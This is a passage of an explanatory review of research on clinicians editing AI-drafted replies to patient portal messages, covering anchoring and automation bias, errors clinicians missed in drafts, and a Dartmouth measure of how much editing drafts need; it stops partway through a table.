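Counting the words a reply shares with its draft can't show whether the clinician kept the model's advice, but someone who reads the replies can judge it. In 2023, researchers at Mass General Brigham, a hospital system in Boston, compared replies that oncologists wrote by hand with replies that the same oncologists edited from GPT-4 drafts, labeling each reply by what it told the patient. *The effect of using a large language model* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2024), a short article in *The Lancet Digital Health*, reports the main results. An earlier preprint, *The impact of responding to patient messages with large language model assistance* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2023), includes the instructions, the labeling rules and most of the detailed numbers.

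The edited replies gave much the same kinds of advice as the drafts, and different kinds from the hand-written replies. Chen and colleagues conclude that physicians may have adopted the model's judgment as well as its wording. The evidence for this is good for some kinds of advice but weak for others, such as whether the patient needs to be seen that day.

### Answering by hand, then from a draft

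The patient messages were simulated. Danielle Bitterman, the oncologist who led the study, wrote a few example scenarios, GPT-4 produced 100 like them, and Bitterman edited each one for realism. Each scenario contained a patient's message and a short summary of the record, with the diagnosis, treatments, medications and last oncology visit. In a separate session, GPT-4 wrote a reply to each message.

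Six radiation oncologists each answered 26 messages by hand and later edited drafts for 26 messages. Of the 100 messages, 56 went to two physicians each and 44 went to one, so each stage produced 156 replies. The researchers did not tell the physicians where the drafts came from, and the physicians thought a person had written 31% of them.

One sample message in the preprint comes from a 55-year-old man two weeks into chemotherapy and radiation for lung cancer. He has been unusually tired for a week, has trouble with daily tasks, and asks if he should be concerned. The hand-written sample reply has questions about other symptoms and which tasks are hard, then a note that fatigue usually peaks a week or two after treatment ends. GPT-4's draft has no questions. It has five self-care tips, such as short naps and light exercise, and advice to talk to his oncologist if the fatigue gets worse.

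Both replies are reassuring, but the physician's leaves the decision open until the patient answers, while the draft recommends self-care. The difference could matter because fatigue during this kind of chemotherapy can also come from anemia or dehydration.

### How the physicians rated the drafts

After editing each draft, the physician rated the original version.

| Rating of the unedited draft | Ratings (of 156) | Share |
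|---|---|---|
| Low likelihood of harm | 128 | 82.1% |
| Improved the physician's efficiency | 120 | 76.9% |
| Acceptable to send without changes | 91 | 58.3% |
| Harm, if it happened, would be severe | 11 | 7.1% |
| Harm, if it happened, would be death | 1 | 0.6% |

Mass General Brigham announced that physicians deemed 82.1% of the drafts safe, though the option they had chosen was a "low" likelihood of harm. The figures for severe harm and death, which total 7.7%, come from a separate question about how bad the harm would be if the draft did cause any. A physician could think harm very unlikely and still answer "severe", so 7.7% is not the chance that a draft would badly hurt a patient. It is also a share of ratings, not of drafts. Because two physicians rated many of the drafts, the 12 ratings behind it could belong to anywhere from six to 12 of the 100 drafts.

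In another respect, the ratings may be too favorable. The physicians who rated the drafts also checked them, so a draft with an error they overlooked would have counted as safe. They made larger edits to the drafts they considered harmful, which suggests they tried to fix the problems they noticed. But nobody rated the edited replies for harm, so it is unknown how many dangerous drafts were still dangerous after editing.

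Most of the harmful drafts misjudged how urgent the situation was or failed to convey it, typically by not telling the patient to seek care immediately. Harvard AIM's *Responding to patient messages using LLMs*, a summary from the researchers' own program, attributes the errors to poor clinical gestalt (the overall sense of how sick a patient is) rather than wrong medical facts. Such errors are hard to catch while editing because every sentence in a draft can be correct while the one telling the patient to come in today is missing.

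### What the drafts added and what they left out

Chen and colleagues sorted the content of replies into ten categories, and a reply could fall into several. "Come to the clinic today" counted as an urgent visit, but "come in if it gets worse" counted only as a contingency plan. A promise to order a test or prescribe a drug counted as a clinical action, unless the writer hedged it with a word like "might".

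The table compares the edited replies with the hand-written ones. Where two physicians had answered the same message, the team used one reply from each pair and then repeated the analysis with the other, so there are two p-values. A p-value below 0.05 is usually considered statistically significant.

| Content of the reply | Edited drafts compared with hand-written replies | p-values |
|---|---|---|
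| Self-care at home | More often | <0.001, <0.001 |
| Contingency plan | More often | <0.001, <0.001 |
| Extensive education | More often | 0.005, 0.031 |
| Clinical action by the physician | Less often | <0.001, <0.001 |
| Urgent visit | Less often, but significant in only one analysis | 0.018, 0.177 |
| Non-urgent visit | No significant difference | 0.159, 0.204 |
| Clarifying questions | No significant difference | 0.209, 0.417 |

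The clearest changes in replies written with a draft were more self-care advice and contingency plans, and fewer promises to order a test or write a prescription. Extensive patient education also increased. These changes match the drafts, which had more education, self-care advice and contingency plans than the hand-written replies, and fewer instructions to come in.

The evidence on visits is weaker. Unedited drafts recommended both urgent and non-urgent visits significantly less often than replies physicians wrote themselves, and edited replies fell in between. Physicians seem to have restored some of the visit recommendations when editing, since "to come in" was among the phrases they most often added. "It is important" was among the phrases they most often removed.

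The drafts made replies much longer. Hand-written replies averaged 34 words, the drafts 169 and the edited drafts 160. In San Diego, where physicians could ignore the drafts, replies grew by only about 18%.

A test of the overall mix of content found no difference between edited replies and drafts (p = 0.81) and a large one between edited and hand-written replies (p < 0.0001). The first result doesn't prove that physicians followed the drafts, because the test compares totals. If a physician deleted "come in today" from one patient's reply and added it to another's, the totals would stay the same even though the advice to both patients had changed. Comparing each edited reply with its own draft would be a better test, and the team has published the replies and labels needed for it.

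### Why the researchers think physicians adopted the model's assessment

When physicians edited AI drafts, their replies contained different kinds of advice from the ones they wrote by hand, and physicians answering the same patient agreed with each other much more. This suggests that the drafts influenced the physicians' decisions as well as their wording.

Chen and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

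κ = (p_o − p_e) ÷ (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of messages on which two physicians agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Across the categories, kappa averaged 0.10 for hand-written replies and 0.52 for edited drafts. Chen and colleagues argue that physicians might have adopted the model's assessment, and ask whether such a tool supports decisions or makes them. They name automation bias and anchoring as likely causes.

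The average hides large differences between categories.

| Content of the reply | Kappa, by hand | Kappa, editing drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Extensive education | −0.02 | 0.90 |
| Clarifying questions | 0.03 | 0.78 |
| Contingency plan | −0.08 | 0.70 |
| Self-care at home | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| Non-urgent visit | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| Urgent visit | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| Clinical action by the physician | −0.12 | −0.02 |

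Agreement among physicians rose most for education, clarifying questions and contingency plans, on which physicians writing without a draft had agreed no more than chance would predict. Much of this rise is close to automatic, because two physicians who both leave the same five tips about fatigue in the draft agree about self-care whether or not either of them thought about it.

Physicians agreed less often about urgent visits when they edited the model's drafts. This suggests that they decided separately who needed to be seen that day, and that some added an instruction to come in where others did not. If they had simply accepted the model's judgment, two physicians editing the same draft should have agreed more often.

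But kappa is unstable when a category is rare. If two physicians each send four of 56 patients to urgent care, with only one patient in common, they agree on 50 of the 56 messages (89%), yet kappa is only 0.19. If few edited replies recommended an urgent visit, a handful of different choices could explain the fall in kappa from 0.41 to 0.24.

The kappa for clinical actions was −0.02. Two physicians would get this value if each promised an action in only one of 56 replies, and not the same one. Other patterns could also produce it, but together with the sharp drop in the previous table, it suggests that promises of tests and prescriptions almost disappeared from the edited replies.

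The preprint contradicts itself on how often physicians thought patients were severely ill, so these ratings can't show whether the drafts changed their judgment. In the text, physicians thought the patient was having a severe medical event in 22% of cases when writing by hand and 34% when editing drafts. In the supplementary table, the figures are nearly reversed, at 33% by hand and 22% with drafts. If the table is right, the drafts may have made patients seem less ill, which would be the study's most direct sign of anchoring. If the text is right, physicians judged more cases severe when editing drafts but did not recommend urgent visits more often.

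### Other explanations

Physicians in the experiment were told to modify the text provided and had no button for a blank reply, so they had little reason to depart from the draft. In live inboxes, clinicians mostly don't start from the draft, and those who do can choose the better ones. In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, error-checking software counted 0.27 errors per draft among those clinicians had used, 60% below the comparison rate of 0.69. The Boston design made such selection impossible, so the experiment probably overstates how much of a model's advice reaches patients overall. Its results are more relevant to replies in which a clinician does click "start with draft".

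Convenience may explain the added patient education. A physician who types 34 words has no time to explain why fatigue builds up during radiation, and may be glad to keep an explanation already in the draft. Chen and colleagues accept this possibility, and describe a "best of both worlds" in which patients get more information with less work for physicians. Under this explanation, physicians need not have changed any decisions.

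Convenience explains the missing clinical actions less well, since "I'll order a blood test" takes a few seconds to add. The physicians may have felt that the draft was already complete, or accepted its home remedies as a substitute for a test. In practice, they might also have ordered the test without mentioning it in the reply. The experiment had no orders to check, so a reply without an action doesn't show that the physician would have taken none.

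Extra self-care advice is harder to dismiss as just information, because telling a patient to rest and take walks is also a decision to wait, especially if the physician would otherwise have asked for a blood test.

The edited replies were not necessarily worse. The team had no correct answers to compare them with, and the replies physicians wrote themselves are an unreliable standard because the physicians agreed only moderately about who needed an urgent visit. If GPT-4 was right that some patients could wait, following its advice spared them a trip.

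Several features of the study limit how far the results apply:

- All six physicians are also authors of the article. They probably edited more carefully than a typical clinician at the end of a clinic day, which would make the influence of drafts look smaller than it is.
- The physicians and the model had the same short summary of the patient. At a real inbox the clinician can open the whole chart and may know the patient, and so has more reason to overrule the draft.
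- GPT-4 wrote most of the patients' messages as well as the replies, so the messages may have suited it better than real ones would.
- Bitterman, who had edited the scenarios, labeled most of the replies alone. The hand-written ones were so short that it would have been easy to tell them apart.

The model is also out of date. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians rated replies to 51 radiation oncology messages without knowing their source. Epic's drafts averaged 2.95 out of 5, while two newer systems, built on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 4.27 and 4.39. The clinicians also thought the newer drafts would need much less editing. The 2023 harm ratings are therefore probably too pessimistic for a current model, though Cao and colleagues did not show that the newer drafts were safe. But if clinicians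 edit less, they will pass on more of the model's advice, so better drafts could increase the influence that worried the Boston team.

The direction of the shift may also differ at other health systems. The Boston drafts recommended fewer visits than physicians did, while a physician in the San Diego pilot complained that its drafts always ended by recommending one. A health system would have to check its own drafts to know which way they shift the advice.

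### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Nobody appears to have repeated the Boston comparison in a live inbox. Guo and colleagues counted 35 studies of AI-drafted replies up to 2025, most of which used simulated or de-identified messages. The closest successor, *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), also reported automation bias in an experiment with nine ophthalmologists. Other recent evidence, from related tasks, is mixed.

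The best evidence against the Boston team's worry is a randomized trial in two Chinese hospitals, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). Patients in two of the three groups talked to a chatbot before seeing a specialist, who received a report with a preliminary diagnosis and suggested tests. Tao and colleagues checked for anchoring by comparing the specialists' notes on these patients with notes on patients who had not used the chatbot. Software could not distinguish the two sets of notes, and the team found no significant difference in history, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment.

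That study was larger and more realistic than Boston's, with 111 specialists and 2,069 patients, but its task differed in ways that should weaken anchoring. The specialists spent about 15 seconds on each report, then met the patient and wrote their own notes, with none of the report's text already in them. The notes were also an imprecise measure, because more than a quarter of the entries that the team compared with the reports were blank. Seeing a model's opinion may influence clinicians less than starting from its text, as they do with a drafted reply.

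Physicians also resist advice more when they have already reached an answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions more accurately with a model's help (82.6%) than without it (70.8%). They resisted 92% of the model's wrong answers when those answers had no supporting citation, but only 35% when they had one. Portal drafts have no citations, which should make clinicians more skeptical, but reading a draft before forming their own opinion should make them less so.

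Nine primary care physicians in *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) were also selective. They adopted some of the model's suggestions, and one rejected its advice to start a thyroid drug before a confirmatory test. Few of their changes made the plan worse. However, physicians reviewing a list of recommendations can accept or reject each item, while those reading a draft that fails to mention urgent care have nothing to reject. Omissions of this kind were the main danger in Boston.

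*Directional AI Advice* (2026) describes a month-long trial that randomized patients' access to a chatbot before their appointments. Clinical decisions shifted in the same direction as the chatbot's advice. The trial doesn't confirm the Boston result, because the physicians had no draft to edit, but it shows that a model's advice can change real care through the patient, even when the physician never asked for it.

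### What a live test would need

A live test has to randomly assign messages to have a draft or not, then compare what patients were told in each group. The software could write a draft for every message and hide half of them at random. Hiding drafts is feasible, since NYU Langone ran its tool silently before staff saw any. The researchers would have to include every reply in the comparison, even those that clinicians began from blank, because a draft can influence a clinician who reads it but doesn't click to use it.

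They would also need to check orders, prescriptions and appointments in the health record to see whether clinicians took the actions missing from their replies. Emergency visits over the following week would give some idea of whether the advice was right.

The trial would have to be large. Suppose physicians without drafts tell 10% of patients to come in the same day, and starting from a draft lowers this to 7%. If every reply in the draft group started from a draft, about 1,350 replies in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If clinicians used the draft for only one reply in five, the overall difference would shrink to 0.6 points, and each group would need about 38,000 replies for the same chance. None of the 2023 pilots had close to that many, but a health system as large as Emory could collect both groups' replies in about ten days. Software would have to label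 the replies, with physicians checking a sample, because there would be too many to label by hand.

A smaller study could ask clinicians for their decision before showing them the draft. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), a randomized trial of diagnosis with 70 physicians, had one group give their own answers before they saw the model's. After they saw the model's answers, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. In an inbox, the clinician could choose "wait", "visit", "test" or "change drug" from a short menu before the draft appeared. The draft would have to be generated before the clinician chose, because Everett and colleagues found signs that their model's supposedly independent opinion was influenced by the physician's.

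The cleanest test of the drafts' influence would vary the advice they propose. A panel of clinicians could identify messages for which two courses of action are equally reasonable, such as a visit this week or monitoring at home, and the software could randomly show a draft proposing one or the other. If replies followed whichever draft appeared, the drafts would be determining the advice, and patients would still receive only advice that the panel considered reasonable.

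A first attempt would not require a new trial, because the San Diego team has already randomized its volunteers. Sorting the volunteers' replies into the Boston categories would show whether physicians with drafts promised fewer tests or recommended more visits, although the pilot was so small that it could detect only a large change.

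## Errors in drafts and how many reviewers caught

In the one experiment that planted errors in AI-drafted portal replies, physicians missed about two thirds of them. Researchers have separately studied the faults in real drafts, but none appear to have counted how many errors reach patients in practice.

### What goes wrong in a draft

Lee, Richards and colleagues (2025), in *Use of a Medical Communication Framework to Assess the Quality*, examined 201 drafts that Epic's tool wrote for real messages to primary care physicians and advanced practice providers at Ohio State. The tool used GPT-3.5, with prompts that staff had revised over four or five rounds. Two physicians compared each draft with a standard framework for good medical communication and marked its strengths and faults in five areas. A draft could have both in the same area.

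| Area | Drafts with a strength | Drafts with a fault | Example of a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building rapport | 87 | 35 | Repeats the patient's phrases but misses the point of the question |
| Gathering information | 43 | 60 | Asks about a problem that isn't the main clinical issue |
| Giving information | 43 | 89 | Covers blood donation when the patient asked about donating a kidney |
| Next steps | 73 | 39 | Agrees to a blood test the patient wants when the clinician needs to know more first |
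| Responding to emotion | 9 | 17 | Ignores the patient's account of living with a condition |

(The abstract has 7 faults for emotion, but this is a misprint for 17.)

The drafts did best on polite phrases and common next steps, and worst where the reply depended on working out what the patient needed. Of the 89 drafts with faulty information, 58 didn't address the patient's question, 32 misdescribed how the clinic works and 21 were simply wrong. Some drafts had more than one of these faults.

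About one draft in ten contained wrong information. A larger share, 74%, had some kind of fault, but that includes clumsy phrasing and isn't an error rate. The count of wrong drafts is probably too low for this model, because the two physicians saw only the message and the draft. They could not have noticed, for example, a draft that recommended continuing a drug the patient had stopped a month earlier. A current system would probably do better, since it uses a stronger model and often has the last clinic note, which this one lacked.

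The draft in the blood test example has an error in decision content that is easy to miss. The reply is courteous and gives the patient what they asked for, but it commits the clinician to a test before anyone has asked about the symptoms.

The physicians would have used about 53% of the 201 drafts, at least in part. Only 53 drafts had no faults, so at least half of those the physicians would have used had at least one. They expected to make major edits to many of these. Of the six clinicians in the pilot that produced the drafts, two left early and the other four voted against adopting the tool, partly because reviewing drafts added to their mental effort.

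Some errors in drafts are not medical. Hu and colleagues describe a simulated study of messages from the accounts of patients aged 12 to 17. When a parent or other proxy wrote the message, the model recognized this only 76% of the time, and in two cases its draft revealed confidential information that nobody had asked for. A clinician can find every medical statement in such a draft correct and still send it to the wrong person. Stanford's 2023 pilot avoided the problem by not drafting replies to proxies.

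### The faults that clinicians filter out

Clinicians in live inboxes tend to start from the better drafts. For *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, researchers ran their error-checking software on 1,570 Stanford drafts from late 2024 and early 2025, of which clinicians had used 132. The used drafts differed most from the unused ones in having fewer visible faults, such as an incomplete answer, the wrong name in the greeting or another patient's data.

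A few subtler errors were slightly more common in the drafts that clinicians used. These included failing to direct the patient to more urgent care, departing from a guideline and leaving out what to do if symptoms get worse. The largest difference was only 1.1 percentage points, and one draft out of the 132 used is 0.8 points, so the differences could easily be due to chance. The pattern is still plausible, because a missing warning, the main danger in Boston, is harder to spot than a wrong name.

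The software's counts are also rough. In a check of 100 drafts, it found 58% of the specific errors a physician had identified, and more than half of the errors it flagged were ones the physician had not marked.

### Three ways to answer 144 questions

In a study by Sharma and colleagues in the summer of 2025, nine ophthalmologists at an Indian eye hospital answered 144 common questions about cataract surgery that patients had asked a chatbot. Three doctors answered each question, each using a different method: writing from scratch, editing a GPT-4o draft directly, or typing instructions for the model to revise its draft. Two other doctors in the group then rated each answer without knowing how it had been written.

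| | From scratch | Editing the draft | Instructing the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful ratings | 14 | 7 | 5 |
| Drafts changed before submission | – | 34 of 144 | 51 of 144 |
| Average time per answer | 52 seconds | 28 seconds | 46 seconds |
| Average time when the doctor changed the draft | – | 50 seconds | 85 seconds |
| Average length | 90 characters | 335 characters | 352 characters |

Answers that began from a draft were rated more accurate, more complete and less harmful than answers written from scratch. Hu and colleagues describe a similar result among retinal specialists, whose answers were rated best for quality when they worked with an AI draft. Doctors who review a draft can therefore produce safer replies than busy doctors writing alone, so any count of errors in drafts needs to be compared with the errors in replies written from scratch.

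However, the setting favored the model. The questions were general and needed no chart, and the doctors' answers averaged about 15 words, which left little room for warnings. One poorly rated answer advised against complete bed rest and invited the patient to resume daily activities but mentioned no limits.

The drafts contained errors, and the doctors corrected some of them. In one draft, the model wrote that surgeons do not put a needle in the eye during cataract surgery, though they do. In another, it recommended six hours without food, which suits general anesthesia, but patients having the usual local anesthetic need only two.

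### Signs of automation bias

The doctors submitted 110 of the 144 drafts in the direct-editing condition unchanged. Based on the averages in the table, they spent about 21 seconds on each, including reading the question. Reading a 60-word draft takes about 15 seconds at a normal pace, which leaves little time to consider what the draft lacks.

In group discussions afterward, doctors said they often left a draft's advice unchanged if it was "not completely wrong", even when they would have given different advice. One doctor tells patients to wait two weeks after surgery before washing their hair, but did not change a draft that recommended one week. Another worried that the drafts "can manipulate our thinking".

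The head-bath example is a clear case of a draft changing the advice a patient gets. The patient is told one week instead of two because the doctor didn't think the difference was worth an edit. A colleague rating the answer might find nothing wrong with it, so a study that counts only errors would miss the change. One doctor pointed out that a hospital might welcome this, since it would want all its surgeons to give the same advice. That is a good argument if the hospital has chosen the standard, but here the standard came from GPT-4o, which the researchers had not adapted to Indian practice.

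### Why instructing the model was easier but added errors

The doctors rated instructing the model to revise an answer as the least demanding method, mentally and physically. They could type a short command, and the software found the right place for the change, matched the grammar and removed repeated phrases. Doctors who edited directly had to do this themselves, and nine of their answers contained informal phrasing, punctuation errors or grammatical mistakes, compared with none of the answers revised by instruction.

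The drawback is that the software can misinterpret a command, as it did in five cases. When told to remove the third sentence, it deleted the second, and when told to "remove from eating onwards", it also deleted two sentences that the doctor wanted to keep. Doctors therefore had to check the original draft, word the instruction, and check the revision. They gave 134 instructions for the 51 answers they changed, which helps explain why these answers took 85 seconds each, longer than writing from scratch.

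The five errors didn't make the final answers more harmful. Doctors caught them quickly because the screen marked additions in green and deletions in red, and they could return to an earlier version. Answers revised by instruction were rated slightly less harmful than those edited directly. A portal without marked changes would carry more risk, because a clinician who asks for a shorter reply may not notice that the sentence about when to seek urgent care is gone.

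### Four planted errors

The 2025 simulation with 20 primary care physicians and 18 drafted replies, mentioned earlier as an example of automation bias, tested review more directly. Researchers from MedStar Health, Georgetown University and the Naval Research Laboratory ran it in the Baltimore-Washington area and had the physicians edit and "send" each reply. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the errors in the four faulty drafts:

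- a typo in the name of a drug
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognize urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated diabetic ketoacidosis in a child, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug

According to PcMED Project, the 20 physicians missed an average of 66.6% of the faulty drafts, or about 53 of 80 chances to catch an error. Only one physician corrected all four drafts. At least 13 physicians missed each error, so the group must have missed all four about equally often. Only five physicians caught a child's medical emergency, and the group overlooked it at least as often as a typo.

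Seven to nine physicians (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft without edits. At least 13 missed each error, so at least four physicians per draft changed something but left the error in. In a live inbox, the log would show these replies as edited, and a hospital might take that as proof of review, although it shows only that the clinician changed some words.

Afterward, 75% of the physicians judged the drafts safe to use and 90% trusted them. All but one had sent at least one reply containing an error, including at least 14 of the 15 who judged the drafts safe. Their confidence is understandable, because nothing in the task alerted them when they missed an error, and clinicians rarely get that feedback in practice either.

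### Why clinicians check a reliable tool less

Checking a draft takes time on every message but helps only when the draft is wrong. If one draft in five has an error, a clinician who checks carefully will find one every few messages and keep looking. If only one in a hundred does, the same clinician may check for days without finding anything. Each draft that looks fine makes the next check seem less necessary, even if the clinician missed errors in some drafts. The simulation's researchers suggest this explanation for their result, since 14 of the 18 drafts were sound.

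Trust in AI suggestions can build quickly. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

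Clinicians also defer more to AI output that is hard to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education. A clinician can check a drug name against the medication list in seconds. But to catch the ketoacidosis error, the physician had to set aside the plausible explanation of a stomach bug and reconsider the child's symptoms. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes omission errors, in which people fail to act because the software didn't prompt them. The drafts about the blood clot and the sick child could easily lead to such errors.

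Reduced checking doesn't make a more accurate tool worse for each draft that a clinician uses. If physicians already miss two thirds of errors, carelessness can raise the number they miss by at most half, so any model that cuts errors by more than a third is still an improvement. The total can rise anyway if clinicians use better drafts more often:

errors sent = replies × share started from a draft × share of those drafts with an error × share of errors missed

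If clinicians start 15% of 1,000 replies from a draft, 10% of those drafts contain an error and clinicians miss 67% of the errors, about ten errors reach patients. With a better model, clinicians might start 60% of replies from a draft, with errors in only 4% of those drafts, and miss 80% of the errors. About 19 errors would then reach patients, although each draft would be less likely to contain one. Whether patients would be worse off depends on how many errors clinicians would have made in the extra 450 replies without drafts.

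### How far the experiments apply

The miss rate of two thirds is the best available estimate for portal drafts, but it is uncertain. With 20 physicians, a 65% miss rate for a single error has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 43% to 82%, and four errors can't represent every kind of error in an inbox. The simulation also had no group answering the same messages without drafts, and some physicians might have missed the signs of a clot or ketoacidosis anyway. It therefore measured how well physicians review drafts, but not how many errors the drafts caused.

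Physicians were probably less careful in the simulation because no patient would read the reply. They also did not know the patients, and knowing that a child has diabetes would make ketoacidosis easier to spot. Fatigue in a real clinic, however, makes errors easier to miss.

The share of faulty drafts in the simulation, 4 of 18 (22%), is close to the 20% of Stanford drafts in which the error-checking software flagged at least one error. But few of the flagged drafts would have been as dangerous as a missed blood clot. Clinicians see serious errors less often in practice, so they may be less alert than the physicians in the simulation.

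As with the Boston experiment, the results apply mainly to replies that clinicians start from a draft. Even for those replies, clinicians answering real patients may edit more than the Indian doctors, who left most drafts unchanged. Guo and colleagues found that drafts in live pilots nearly always needed edits before sending.

### Harm in live use

No published study appears to have counted the errors that clinicians sent to patients from AI drafts, or the patients those errors harmed. Hu and colleagues found that none of their 23 studies involved patients who had received such replies during a pilot. The 7.1% of Boston ratings that mentioned severe harm were for unedited drafts written for simulated patients. According to Patient Care Online (2026), a Dartmouth study of drafts will next measure editing time, clinician and patient ratings, and workload, which would not fill this gap.

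At Stanford, clinicians used 8.4% of the drafts that the software checked, and those had an average of 0.27 errors each. If clinicians missed two thirds of the errors, as in the simulation, very roughly 15 errors would reach patients per 1,000 drafts checked. Many would be trivial, such as a cold tone, and the errors in the simulation were harder to catch than most, so the number of harmful errors is probably far smaller. It is still unlikely to be zero in a health system that answers thousands of messages a day.

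Incident reports are unlikely to show how often reviewers miss errors in drafts. Taylor (2025), in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Patient Safety Events*, began to look for AI-related events in the database to which Pennsylvania's health facilities report safety problems. But someone has to notice an error and connect it to a draft before it can be reported there. If a patient delays seeking care because a reply lacked a warning, staff may not link the later visit to the reply.

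Research on other tools has come closer to counting harmed patients. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* examined software that advised clinicians in African primary care. Evaluators considered 115 responses, or 7.8%, potentially harmful, including 37 with major safety concerns. They judged that clinicians had fully adopted this advice in 25 cases and partly adopted it in 42. Clinicians followed at least some of it 58% of the time, close to the miss rate in the portal simulation. The evaluators judged only possible harm, so the study doesn't show how many patients got worse.

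Physicians have also logged errors during ordinary work. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a pilot of AI scribes in which 31 physicians assessed 356 of 7,545 notes for omissions, invented content and other errors, and rated how much harm each error could do if uncorrected. Portal clinicians could do the same for a random sample of drafts, though they would record only the errors they noticed.

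Counting missed errors requires a reader other than the clinician who sent the reply. The Stanford dataset contains the replies that clinicians sent, so two physicians with access to the charts could read the 132 that began from a draft and mark any remaining errors. They should also read an equal number that clinicians wrote themselves to similar questions, without being told which replies began from a draft, because the Indian doctors' own answers received twice as many harmful ratings as the ones they edited from drafts.

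## Dartmouth, 2026: how far drafts are from what the physician would write

A draft can be free of errors and still differ from what the clinician would have told the patient. Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, measured that difference for primary care messages at Dartmouth Health, a rural health system in New Hampshire. They estimate that the best AI drafts would reduce a clinician's editing by about a quarter, about as much as using another clinician's reply as the draft. The team presented the work in July 2026 at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, a leading conference on language technology.

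### Seven hundred test messages

The team collected about 146,000 exchanges from 10,105 patients between 2020 and 2024, each consisting of a patient's message and a clinician's written reply. They used 144,000 of these for training and tested drafts on 700 messages. Along with each message, the model received a chart summary listing the patient's age range, sex, active problems, recent diagnoses and visits, and medications. The summary had no section for visit notes or test results.

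| Test set | Messages | Who wrote the reply used for comparison | Average reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent replies | 300 real | 196 clinicians, in the course of their work | 55 words |
| Ideal replies | 300 real | Four primary care nurses, paid for their time | 53 words |
| Synthetic messages | 100 partly invented | A primary care physician, paid for their time | 70 words |

The team asked the paid clinicians what they would write with unlimited time. The form had a separate box for each of eight kinds of content, including sympathy, questions about symptoms, and advice on what to do if things get worse.

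Three of the six language models were small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers: Llama 3, Aloe (a medical version of Llama) and Qwen3. The team ran the other three (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-OSS) only on the synthetic messages, because it kept real patient data on its own server.

No clinician edited the drafts in a live inbox, and the hospital did not allow the models to answer real patients. The team estimated how much editing the drafts would need by comparing texts and did not measure editing time.

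### Counting sentences to add and delete

Groningen's overlap scores counted shared words. Seegmiller and colleagues instead trained a small language model to compare meaning. For each sentence in the clinician's reply, the model checks whether the draft has a passage that the clinician would not have to rewrite. For example, "Have you eaten anything out of the ordinary for you?" matches a draft's question about recent changes in diet, but "Please let us know if you have any issues with getting the medication" does not match a general invitation to ask questions. The model's labels agreed with human labels on 96% of 50 test sentences.

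The team then counted the matched sentences, the sentences the clinician would have to add and the ones they would have to delete:

precision = matched ÷ (matched + deleted)

recall = matched ÷ (matched + added)

edit-F1 = 2 × matched ÷ (2 × matched + added + deleted)

Precision is the share of the draft worth keeping, and recall is the share of the clinician's reply that the draft already covers. Edit-F1 combines the two.

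In the lisinopril example, the draft has four sentences, and the clinician changes only the one about continuing the drug. Three sentences match, one is deleted and one is added, so edit-F1 is 6/8, or 0.75. The same reply scored 0.988 on the Wisconsin measure. The Dartmouth score is therefore much more sensitive to a reversed decision, but it gives every sentence equal weight, so a draft would also score 0.75 if the clinician rewrote only the closing line.

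### What a 26% reduction means

Gemini had the highest edit-F1, 0.26, with a prompt that described the eight kinds of content. Seegmiller and colleagues interpret this as a 26% reduction in editing. The formula's baseline is a clinician who deletes the whole draft, sentence by sentence, and then writes a full reply. In practice, a clinician who dislikes a draft can start a blank reply without deleting anything.

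The drafts look worse when compared with a blank reply. Gemini's precision was 0.20 and its recall 0.43. If these averages held for a ten-sentence reply, the draft would have about 21 sentences, and about four would match. The clinician would write six sentences instead of ten but would also have to read and delete 17. The draft would save time only if reading and deleting a sentence took less than about a quarter as long as writing one.

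Editing a draft is probably faster than writing a reply from scratch, but the margin is small. At typical speeds of 250 words a minute for reading and 40 for typing, reading a sentence takes about 16% as long as typing it. At those speeds, Gemini's draft would save roughly 9% of the time. Drafts from the small models without any training had a precision of 0.07 on the ideal replies, and by the same calculation, using them would take about a third longer than writing from scratch. These estimates leave out the time clinicians spend thinking, which could favor either method.

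In Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, Tim Burdick, a family physician on the team, guesses that a draft would help substantially only if clinicians had to edit less than 30% of it. The team estimates that even the best drafts need far more editing than that. Burdick also suggests that better drafts could save a busy clinician an hour or two a day. At a 25% saving, a clinician would save one hour only if they otherwise spent four hours a day answering messages, or about 55 replies at Stanford's average time.

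### Too long, too much advice and too few questions

Dartmouth lists three common faults in the drafts: they were too long, contained irrelevant or inaccurate medical details, and didn't ask follow-up questions. Dividing recall by precision roughly estimates a draft's length relative to the reply it is compared with. By this estimate, drafts from the untrained small models had nearly four times as many sentences as the ideal replies, and Gemini's had about twice as many as the physician's replies to the synthetic messages.

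The table shows how many replies contained each kind of content, as labeled by software. The second column is an average across all three test sets, and the last two are averages across the three small models.

| Content | Replies clinicians sent | All clinician replies | Untrained drafts | Drafts after both training stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
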